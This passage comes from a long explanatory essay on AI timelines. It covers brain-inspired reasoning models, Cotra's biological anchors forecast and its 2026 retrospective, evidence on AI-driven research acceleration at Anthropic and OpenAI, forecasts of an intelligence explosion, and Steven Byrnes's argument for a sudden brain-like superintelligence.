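| Use 30 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best result |

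HRM's hierarchy therefore contributed little. Its modules were transformer blocks, the same components that language models use, and even its small remaining advantage may have come from using more computation. The outer loop mattered far more, mostly during training. When tested with a single pass, a model trained with 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

Engineers did not need a new discovery about the brain to build HRM's loop, since AI researchers had already put a similar loop around a transformer in 2018, in a design called the Universal Transformer. The brain may still have inspired the loop, and Wang and colleagues could argue that it is also brain-like because the cortex has many feedback connections.

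The training method raises more doubt about whether HRM has general intelligence. HRM trained on the worked examples from the puzzles it would later have to solve. This was fair, because its training data did not include the answers it had to produce. But each puzzle had an identification code, and the model learned to associate that code with a rule. It could not use the worked examples in a new puzzle without a known code, whereas a person or a language model can read them and try to infer the rule.

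### Smaller successors

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model replaces HRM's two modules with one tiny network, which repeatedly revises its working notes and then its answer. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with seven million weights, about a quarter as many as HRM. Dropping the brain-like hierarchy made the model smaller and better. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), which presents another successor, also suggests that repetition may explain most of HRM's success.

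The new model kept some of the old weaknesses. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that its accuracy fell to zero when researchers replaced the correct puzzle code with a blank or random one. Voting among answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added about 11 points, and the model reached most of its accuracy at the first of its repeated reasoning steps. Researchers were still simplifying the design in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (November 2026).

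"Dragon Hatchling", a 2025 model from the company Pathway, imitates the way connections between neurons strengthen during learning. Pathway tested a successor, *BDH-CQ* (2026), on the ARC-AGI puzzles and says it costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model, according to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*. A comparison on one family of puzzles cannot show that BDH-CQ is as capable as the OpenAI model in general.

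### A planner modelled on the hippocampus

Wolfgang Maass and his colleagues at Graz University of Technology, working with Italian researchers, made a more limited claim for a planning system they published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. They based it on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that is important for memory and navigation. Liu (2026), in *New AI Model Distils the Human Brain's Efficient Logic into Algorithms*, a Chinese news report, describes the three mechanisms they borrowed:

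- **A cognitive map.** The system encodes how situations relate to one another, which gives it a sense of the direction in which a goal lies.
- **Random proposals.** It generates possible futures by chance, much as the brain seems to do when it imagines what might happen.
- **Reusable parts.** It breaks information and plans into components that it can combine in new ways.

The system generates several possible routes to a goal, evaluates them as it goes, and moves toward the goal step by step. If the situation changes, it can plan again without retraining. Maass and his colleagues tested it on navigating a two-dimensional space, locating itself in an abstract space with more dimensions, and building and taking apart block structures.

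The mechanisms borrowed from the brain do the planning themselves, so the brain analogy describes how the system works. But the tasks are small and have clearly defined goals, and a system that can plan how to stack blocks may be unable to decide which problem in physics is worth solving. The researchers intend it for robots and self-driving cars, which must plan on the spot with little power, rather than as a replacement for language models.

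## The biological anchors forecast and what followed, 2020–2026

Researchers can also use the brain to estimate what it would take to build machines that do not copy it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra assumed that developers would train it much as they trained the neural networks of 2020. She used facts about the brain and its evolution to estimate how much computation the training would take, then estimated when somebody could afford it.

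### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain

Cotra took her figure for the brain's computing power from a colleague, Joseph Carlsmith, who published *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* in 2020. Carlsmith used several methods, the most direct of which counts signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and its neurons fire on average between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to model each signal, modeling the whole brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS (operations per second). Bostrom had assumed in 1998 that every synapse carries 100 signals a second, at least 100 times Carlsmith's rate.

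Carlsmith also used physics to estimate an upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, this is also the maximum number of operations the brain can perform each second.

He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOPS is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. Both estimates assume the right software, which he thought might be very hard to create.

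### The six anchors

Cotra assumed that a transformative network would be about ten times less efficient than the brain and would use 10¹⁶ operations for each second of thought. That is the cost of running it. To train it, developers must run it on a huge number of examples:

training computation = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra used the term "horizon length" for the seconds per example, meaning how long the network must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one that learns to run a company might not get it for months. The number of examples grows with the number of weights. Suppose a brain-sized network has 3 × 10¹⁴ weights and needs the same number of examples. With a horizon of 30 seconds, training takes 10¹⁶ operations per second × 30 seconds per example × 3 × 10¹⁴ examples,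 or about 10³² operations. With a horizon of eight hours it takes about 10³⁵, and with a year about 10³⁸.

Cotra did not know which biological comparison was right, so she used six and gave each a weight. The computation figures in the table come from round numbers like those above, and her own distributions were very wide.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Computation, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
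| Human lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs while growing up | 10²⁴ before adjustment | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from examples lasting seconds or minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with examples lasting hours or days | 10³⁵ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with examples lasting months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
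| Genome | The network has about as many weights as the genome has bytes, and learns from long examples | 10³² to 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all our ancestors' nervous systems performed | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The lifetime figure is 10¹⁵ FLOPS for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra adjusted it upwards because early human designs usually perform worse than their counterparts in nature. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit into 750 million bytes. A network with one weight per byte would need far fewer training examples than a brain-sized one.

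To estimate the computation done by evolution, Cotra assumed a population of about 10²¹ tiny worms, each with a nervous system that performs 10⁴ operations a second. Over a billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, they would perform about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations, usually rounded to 10⁴¹.

The weights add up to 90%. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, explains that Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were much too low. Her combined estimate was around 10³⁵ operations, about twelve orders of magnitude more than OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020.

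### From operations to dates

Cotra then forecast how quickly developers would close that gap. She expected computing to get cheaper, companies to spend more on each training run, and researchers to find algorithms that achieve the same result with fewer operations. Together these raise what forecasters call effective compute. If developers use twice as many operations, and new algorithms need only a third as many to achieve the same result, effective compute rises sixfold.

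Scott Alexander reviewed the report in 2022 in *Biological Anchors*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He gives Cotra's results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The same year, Cotra moved her own median estimate earlier, to 2040. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research might be enough to transform the world, and that developers could train it on fairly short examples.

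Cotra's original model estimated only when transformative AI would arrive. It did not account for AI speeding up AI research, so it could not show how quickly machines would then surpass human intelligence.

### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* in 2021. The essay is a series of imaginary conversations, the first with Moravec, who in 1988 expected human-level AI in about 2010. Moravec based his forecast on the computing power of a single brain. Cotra's estimate was many trillions of times larger, which suggests that such forecasts depend more on the choice of anchor than on any biological measurement.

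His main objection was that brains and computers use resources in completely different ways. A brain needs 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought the number of operations was no better a guide, because the number a task takes depends on how well the programmer understands it. A programmer who knew exactly how to build a mind might need very little computation, while one who had no idea how to do it might fail with any amount.

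In one of Cotra's own sources, for example, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained a series of image-recognition networks until each matched AlexNet, the best of 2012. By 2019 this took 44 times fewer operations, though the human visual system had not changed.

Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's dates were too late. He argued that researchers would keep looking for entirely new methods, and that if current ones would take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find a better one first. This objection does not depend on his first, since someone could accept Cotra's forecasting method and still expect a faster way to build AI.

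Cotra's defenders could agree with much of this and treat her estimate as a soft upper limit. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, took roughly this view. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. In an earlier summary on his blog Cold Takes, he argued that developers will probably reach some of the report's more extreme levels of computation this century. If the amount of computation that evolution used becomes affordable, it would be surprising if nobody could build transformative AI.

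That is a reasonable defence of "probably this century" but a poor one of the median forecast of 2052, because it gives only an upper limit. It also assumes that training at such a scale would work, and adding up the operations in worms' nervous systems cannot show that.

### One wrong parameter

Alexander returned to the forecast in 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He thinks Cotra was right that AI would improve fairly smoothly as developers used more computation, and that the new method Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. Yudkowsky was right that 2052 was too late, but that was because ordinary deep learning succeeded sooner.

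Cotra's largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but between 2020 and 2025 they became about 3.0 times as efficient each year, according to Epoch AI data that John Crox used in a 2025 assessment. Computing also grew faster than forecast, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold.

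Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Hernandez and Brown's result amounts to an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year, and she used a lower rate because a transformative model seemed harder to improve than an image classifier. Alexander explains that the newest language models were in fact easier to improve, because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for AlexNet's task, while language models still had much more room for them.

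At 3.6-fold growth a year from 2020, developers would take about 22 years to cross twelve orders of magnitude, finishing in about 2042. At 10.7-fold, they would take less than 12 years and finish in about 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she expected growth in spending to slow down. Crox put the new figures into a version of Cotra's model revised by Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI takeoff, and got 2030.

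Alexander treats this as encouraging for forecasters, because correcting one or two numbers produces a date that most experts would now find plausible. But the corrected date is still unconfirmed, since transformative AI has not yet arrived. He is comparing a 2020 forecast with forecasts from 2026, which rest partly on the same trends in computation.

The correction also supports part of Yudkowsky's criticism. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only about a year. Alexander found that keeping just the brain-sized network with a medium horizon would barely change the result. The biology therefore provided a rough estimate of the compute needed, and the date depended mostly on a trend in engineering. The blogger nostalgebraist had complained at the time that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two such trends. Marius Hobbhahn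 of Apollo Research thought the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for some of them.

### Fifteen orders of magnitude short of evolution

AI companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. A LessWrong user noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, though another replied that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". The highest estimate for any model is 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data, which uses Epoch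 AI's database.

So 10²⁶ is 100 times Cotra's unadjusted lifetime figure and 10¹⁵ times less than her evolution anchor. (Alexander's retrospective puts the evolution anchor at 10⁴⁵, which would make the gap 19 orders of magnitude, but 10⁴¹ is the figure from Cotra's report.)

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, efficiency gains would close the gap of about 10¹⁵ in a little over 19 years, compared with about 31 years at the threefold rate that Crox used.

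These dates should not be taken literally, because efficiency gains will surely run out before then. If algorithms became 10¹⁵ times as efficient across the board, developers could train one of today's Claude models with 10¹¹ operations, which a home graphics card performs in about a thousandth of a second. Larger training runs could close part of the gap, and the computation used to train notable models has grown 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If both trends continued, the gap would close in under 11 years, but the largest training run would then be about five million times as big as today's.

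Another problem is that the two numbers measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied models that learn from text. People with already evolved brains wrote that text, and it contains knowledge accumulated over thousands of years. A language model can learn arithmetic or the rules of evidence by predicting sentences about them, but a population of evolving networks would have to discover these things itself, or somebody would have to build an environment that rewarded learning them.

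Better ways of learning from text may not help a search that has no text. Evolution also wastes computation that gradient descent does not, as the amount of computation EGGROLL needed showed even for a small language model. The success of language models therefore shows that developers can build very capable machines with fewer than 10⁴¹ operations if they can use what evolution and human culture have already produced, but not how many operations they would need without that help.

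Cotra's smaller anchors allow a more informative comparison because they describe trained neural networks. Her figures assume the algorithms of 2020. If efficiency has tripled every year since, 10²⁶ operations now achieve what about 7 × 10²⁸ would have achieved then. If it has grown sixfold a year, the equivalent is about 5 × 10³⁰. Both are below the round figure of 10³² for a short-horizon network, yet today's models already complete many tasks that take people hours. Either the short-horizon anchor was too high for such work, or the brain is a poor guide to how large a network must be. Steven Byrnes expects a brain-like design to need much less computation still.

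### A faster fall in loss

The record of language models also bears on how fast AI might surpass the human level. One of the few measures that cover several years is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct word fragment. With natural logarithms, a model that typically gives the right fragment a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69.

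In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the company's own unpublished code. Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, analysed them with two colleagues. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and seven times as fast since then, by 0.156 a year. If a model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 50%, a year of progress would raise that to about 51% at the old rate and to more than 58% at the new one. Under the usual scaling laws each further reduction takes more computation than the last, so a slowdown would have been less surprising. The data are good evidence that pretraining is still improving models, and *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) reaches the same conclusion.

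They are weaker evidence of a lasting acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposed that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, part of the sudden fall is delayed progress, and the rate should drop once OpenAI has caught up. A few months of data cannot distinguish this catch-up from a permanent change.

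A lower loss also does not translate directly into ability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, two earlier OpenAI models, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, whose effects pretraining loss does not measure.

The broader capability indices show no comparable break in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggest this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, though they call this only a hypothesis. The indices did speed up earlier. In the two years after April 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering, the best score on Epoch AI's index grew almost twice as fast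 as in the two years before.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Fast progress counts as recursive self-improvement only if AI itself is causing it. METR looked for this inside Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR had unusual access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

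Others have read the same acceleration differently. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers also need computers to test their ideas. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, doubling research compute raises progress by 37% with no extra labour, and tripling it raises progress by 64%. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more compute for them, and that allowing for this reduces AI's direct share to less than half. AI could still be an indirect cause if it made the extra compute worth buying, but the distinction matters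 for takeoff because a company cannot add chips as quickly as it can copy software.

nostalgebraist suggested another possibility in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have been the reason. Anthropic's made a similar jump in late 2025. Both companies may simply have gained once from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times. A single doubling in pace is a much less dramatic event than the start of a chain reaction.

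### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion in 2027

METR's estimate strongly influenced the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In August 2026, even its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. The group defines this as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than do without it.

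Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that such AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They used METR's estimate to calculate that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast (about 2^0.8). Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

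| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff members' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up for each point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
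| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them extend the same recent acceleration and several rely on Anthropic's own data. The result also depends on where the true value falls in METR's wide range. If Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times its historical rate, the same calculation would put AI's contribution at about 1.2, and the case for a sharp revision would be much weaker.

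The group's record is mixed, too. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Yet they now estimate that AI's effect on research is five months ahead of the scenario. Both could be true if AI's usefulness to AI researchers is growing faster than its benchmark scores, but then benchmarks would be a poor guide to takeoff. The group's forecasts also shift quickly with new evidence. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

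If the November forecasts are right, AI could pass from replacing the best AI researchers to beating experts at almost everything within months, which would be a fast takeoff or close to one. Whether it would do so with a fixed supply of chips depends on a number that Davidson calls *r*:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

This is an attempt to measure what Bostrom called recalcitrance. In Davidson's model, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, because each improvement in AI research produces more than enough extra research to make the next one. Progress slows when *r* is below 1.

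Past data may exaggerate *r*, because some algorithms become more useful as training runs grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example. A company trains a new model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, where its old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶, a 3.3-fold gain. At last year's scale of 10²⁵, the new algorithms would have given only a 2.5-fold gain. The lower number applies if chips stay fixed during the explosion. Davidson considers the difference small. On a logarithmic scale, however, it lowers the growth rate, and therefore *r*, by about a quarter in his example, enough to bring an *r* of 1.2 below the threshold of 1. He asks companies to publish the measurements needed to settle the question.

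### Real work and slow institutions

The forecasts assume that AI is becoming good at judging which research is worth doing. In the AI Futures Project's full model, the median run that matches METR's estimate has AI equalling an ordinary researcher at this by September 2026. Epoch AI's tests on its own work suggest a lower level. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that Epoch graded six recent models by hand on tasks its employees do, and that none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

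In Epoch AI's research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. AI may be further ahead at designing language models than at Epoch AI's kind of research, because a program can often score the result. But an AI researcher that cannot tell good work from bad would waste much of the extra speed.

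In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They think the speed at which AI changes society will depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations adapt. A hospital that gets a better diagnostic program still has to retrain its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and satisfy its regulator.

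This argument is strong for the economy but weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research the day they finish training it. Slow institutions could delay the effects of AI in most of the world while a few laboratories moved much faster. Those laboratories would still need chips, electricity and permission to build data centres, so their speed would depend on how much they could improve their algorithms with the machines they already had.

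## The case for sudden superintelligence from brain-like AI, 2021–2026

The forecasts for 2027 all concern large companies whose AI speeds up their own research. Steven Byrnes instead expects superintelligence to come from a small group using few chips and a method that most of the industry ignores. Byrnes trained as a physicist and has worked on AI safety full-time since 2021. He studies brain-like AGI as a hazard and thinks it would probably kill everyone.

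He published the forecast in *Foom & Doom 1* in June 2025 and added a note to it in July 2026. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence, and that most of them consider his scenario extremely unlikely or already refuted.

### One brain design

For Byrnes, an AGI would be able to write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. People have done this, so some algorithm can. His argument that the algorithm is fairly simple runs as follows:

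1. The cortex is the main source of human intelligence. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers, and works as a more or less uniform learning algorithm.
2. The instructions for building the whole brain fit into the genome, which is small.
3. Little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet the human brain, with essentially the same design throughout, invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the African savannah.
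4. There is therefore a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet discovered.
5. Language models lack this core, and their developers make up for it with enormous amounts of computation and engineering.

The third step has the most radical consequence. Byrnes expects that a company could have a brain-like AGI operate an unfamiliar robot without anyone having to adapt the AGI first. A person given the controls of a new robot gets much better within a few hours, and he thinks the AGI would learn the same way. An economist might instead expect engineers to spend months adapting the AI, and many AI researchers would expect another AI to do the adapting.

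The first step is more open to challenge. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* had worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex. This commenter thought that the cortex and a transformer do roughly the same thing, because both build a large predictive model of the world. On this view, language models mainly lack counterparts to the parts of the brain outside the cortex, and AGI would be a language model with additions. Another commenter noted that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well but not much better, which suggests that researchers have found most of what there is to find. A third replied that the alternatives might share a limit because they share a general approach.

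Byrnes answers that AI researchers already know about the brain's other learning mechanisms and use them where they help. If he is right, the missing piece must be in the cortex. But nobody can confirm that without knowing how the cortex works, and the equal performance of several networks fits either view.

### What the genome can and cannot show

The genome's 750 million bytes set a loose upper limit on the length of the brain's inherited instructions. At 40 characters a line, a program of that size would have about 19 million lines, far more than anyone needs to define and train a language model. Much of the genome has nothing to do with learning, so the relevant part is probably much smaller. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, still thinks the parts of the brain that learn are much more complicated than a language model's learning algorithm.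 Byrnes thinks people easily overestimate the brain's complexity.

Short instructions can also be very hard to find. A ten-digit safe combination is short, but there are ten billion possibilities. Evolution tested its instructions on an enormous number of animals over hundreds of millions of years, and their length does not show how much searching that took. The genome also depends on cells that can read it and on a developing body that supplies part of the structure, so its length understates what evolution provided.

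Byrnes can accept most of this, because he does not claim that brain-like AGI will be easy to discover. The genome supports his claim that the design is compact, but gives little evidence of when someone will find it. A compact design could still contain several ideas that researchers have to discover one by one.

### A gaming card and thirty person-years

Byrnes's numbers are what make his forecast so unusual.

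| Quantity | Byrnes's estimate | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Computation to train a human-level AGI | 1,000 times less than for a language model in 2022 | About 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 |
| Research needed to get from first relevance to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years | Millions of person-years in *AI 2027* |
| Time needed for the same step | 0 to 2 years | Months in *AI 2027* |
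| Arrival of superintelligence | Probably 5 to 25 years from 2025 | Superhuman AI researchers probably in 2027, according to the AI Futures Project |

A thousandth of GPT-4's computation is 2 × 10²² operations, or 2 × 10¹³ operations a second over the billion seconds of Cotra's lifetime anchor. That rate is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain and one-fiftieth of his preferred figure. The estimate is therefore possible but optimistic, and it assumes that the new algorithm learns as efficiently as the brain.

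Byrnes thinks one gaming graphics card could run such an AGI at human speed and also train it, though training might take many months. He expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips instead. Ten chips running at 10¹⁵ operations a second each would finish training in about 23 days, close to the couple of weeks he suggests. Tens of thousands of groups could afford ten such chips, so a government that monitored every large data centre could still miss the project.

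Byrnes admits that the dates are much less certain. To show how quickly a field can change, he points out that language models went from almost nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. A commenter objected that neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's core algorithm, so there is no good reason to expect it within ten years. Another replied that experiments on this scale have only recently become affordable. Performing 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a human lifetime's worth by that commenter's estimate, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 by 2030. Cheaper experiments make a discovery more likely, but they help only if someone has the right idea to test. In mid-2026 Byrnes was still giving a range of 5 to 25 years.

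### Why the takeoff would be sharp

Language models became useful early because they learn by imitation. A model trained on text where people follow one sentence with another tends to do the same, so it can use human knowledge that it could never have worked out for itself. Byrnes thinks this also limits them, because it is unclear how imitation could take them far beyond what people already know.

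He expects brain-like AGI to learn differently. It would learn from people, but it would have to make sense of what they said. A person who hears something she does not understand will probably ask what it means instead of repeating it the next time the subject comes up. Children can even create a language without one to copy, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

Byrnes compares this with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. It began with random moves, and once it reached the level of a good human player, it needed little extra research to go much further. Byrnes thinks that until a brain-like AGI can use language and reason well, language models will do everything useful more cheaply, and few people will take notice of it. By the time it can do something impressive that language models cannot, he thinks its developers will have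 solved nearly all the problems between it and superintelligence. A single training run might even produce that first impressive ability and superintelligence in the same week.

After that, developers could add artificial neurons, run the machine faster, make it more curious, copy it and combine what the copies had learned. Byrnes imagines a million high-speed versions of the mathematician John von Neumann in constant communication. If their training had left out a subject such as cryptocurrency, they might spend a day reading about it, which for them would be months or years of thought, and then understand it better than any human expert.

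Byrnes's argument therefore does not depend on recursive self-improvement. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be so low that intelligence could rise quickly without more effort. AI might also begin improving AI, but that would only shorten the last part of an already short period. Byrnes disagrees with Yudkowsky here, arguing that an AI good enough to transform AI research would already be extremely capable in every other field, so the decisive step would have come earlier.

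The AlphaZero example is the weakest part of this argument. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, the engineer Jacob Cannell points out that AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games than any person could in a lifetime. Go is also so simple that a tiny program can predict exactly what each move will do to the board. A machine that is learning to run a company cannot play millions of perfectly simulated practice games against itself.

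Greenblatt used the program's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, to estimate how long it takes to pass through the human range. Between about hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. Allowing for developers choosing a different design for each scale, he estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI in general, he expects slower gains near the top of the human range, about 1.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely human abilities vary) for every tenfold increase in computation. He puts a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman one 7.5 above it, so closing that gap of 5.5 at the slower rate would take about 38,000 times as much computation.

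Even this would not necessarily prevent a sharp takeoff. If human-level AGI takes only 2 × 10²² operations, 300 times as much is 6 × 10²⁴, less than developers used for GPT-4. Multiplying by 38,000 instead gives 8 × 10²⁶, close to the highest estimate for any existing model. Companies could perform either amount of computation on their existing machines. But if the first human-level version needed 1,000 times as much computation as Byrnes expects, the larger figure would rise to 8 × 10²⁹, and developers would have to wait for better algorithms or many more chips. The case for a sharp takeoff therefore depends heavily on his estimate of the brain's computation.

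### Why nobody has found it yet

Companies spending billions of dollars on AI have a strong reason to find such a powerful method, if one exists. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely appear suddenly, many years after they first became possible. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin, and Judea Pearl's fairly simple framework for reasoning about cause and effect, which followed decades of confusion. None of these had attracted as much money or talent as AI. The cortex is better evidence, because it shows that researchers have not yet discovered every important learning algorithm.

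His other example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was still unproved in June 2025 despite a $1 million prize. Byrnes argued that a solution can be elegant in hindsight and still take a very long time to find. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, though it had made progress on a related problem. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with Claude on 20 November. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification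 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The logic of the example still holds after the proof. Mathematicians failed for 167 years to prove something that was true and provable, so a long, well-rewarded search can miss an answer that exists. The proof gives less support to Byrnes's suggestion that hard problems often have simple solutions. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that computer checks also confirmed a version with 76,000 lines. That version is much shorter but hardly simple, although a formal proof includes many steps that people would leave out.

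The example now counts against another part of his forecast. Byrnes expected people to find the next kind of AI, with language models helping only as earlier software had. He compared the models to PyTorch, a library of programs for building neural networks. But in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who guided the approach, as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude evidently did much of the work on a major discovery, which is more than a programming library does, so language models might also help to find a new learning algorithm, and sooner than Byrnes expects.

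We cannot conclude that language models will invent the new method. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but nobody can run a similar check on an incomplete theory of the cortex. Researchers would have to build and train each candidate, and a good idea might do badly in a small test because another part of the theory was missing. Byrnes says that even if language models do invent the method, he is concerned with what happens afterwards. His prediction of a sharp takeoff could still hold in that case, but his claim that it will come from a small group would be weaker, since the companies with the best language models would have an advantage.

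### What language models cannot do

Byrnes also has to explain why language models will not reach superintelligence first. He says categorically that they never will, even with better training and tools, but *Foom & Doom 1* does not argue for this claim. He gave some of his reasons in an interview in early 2026.

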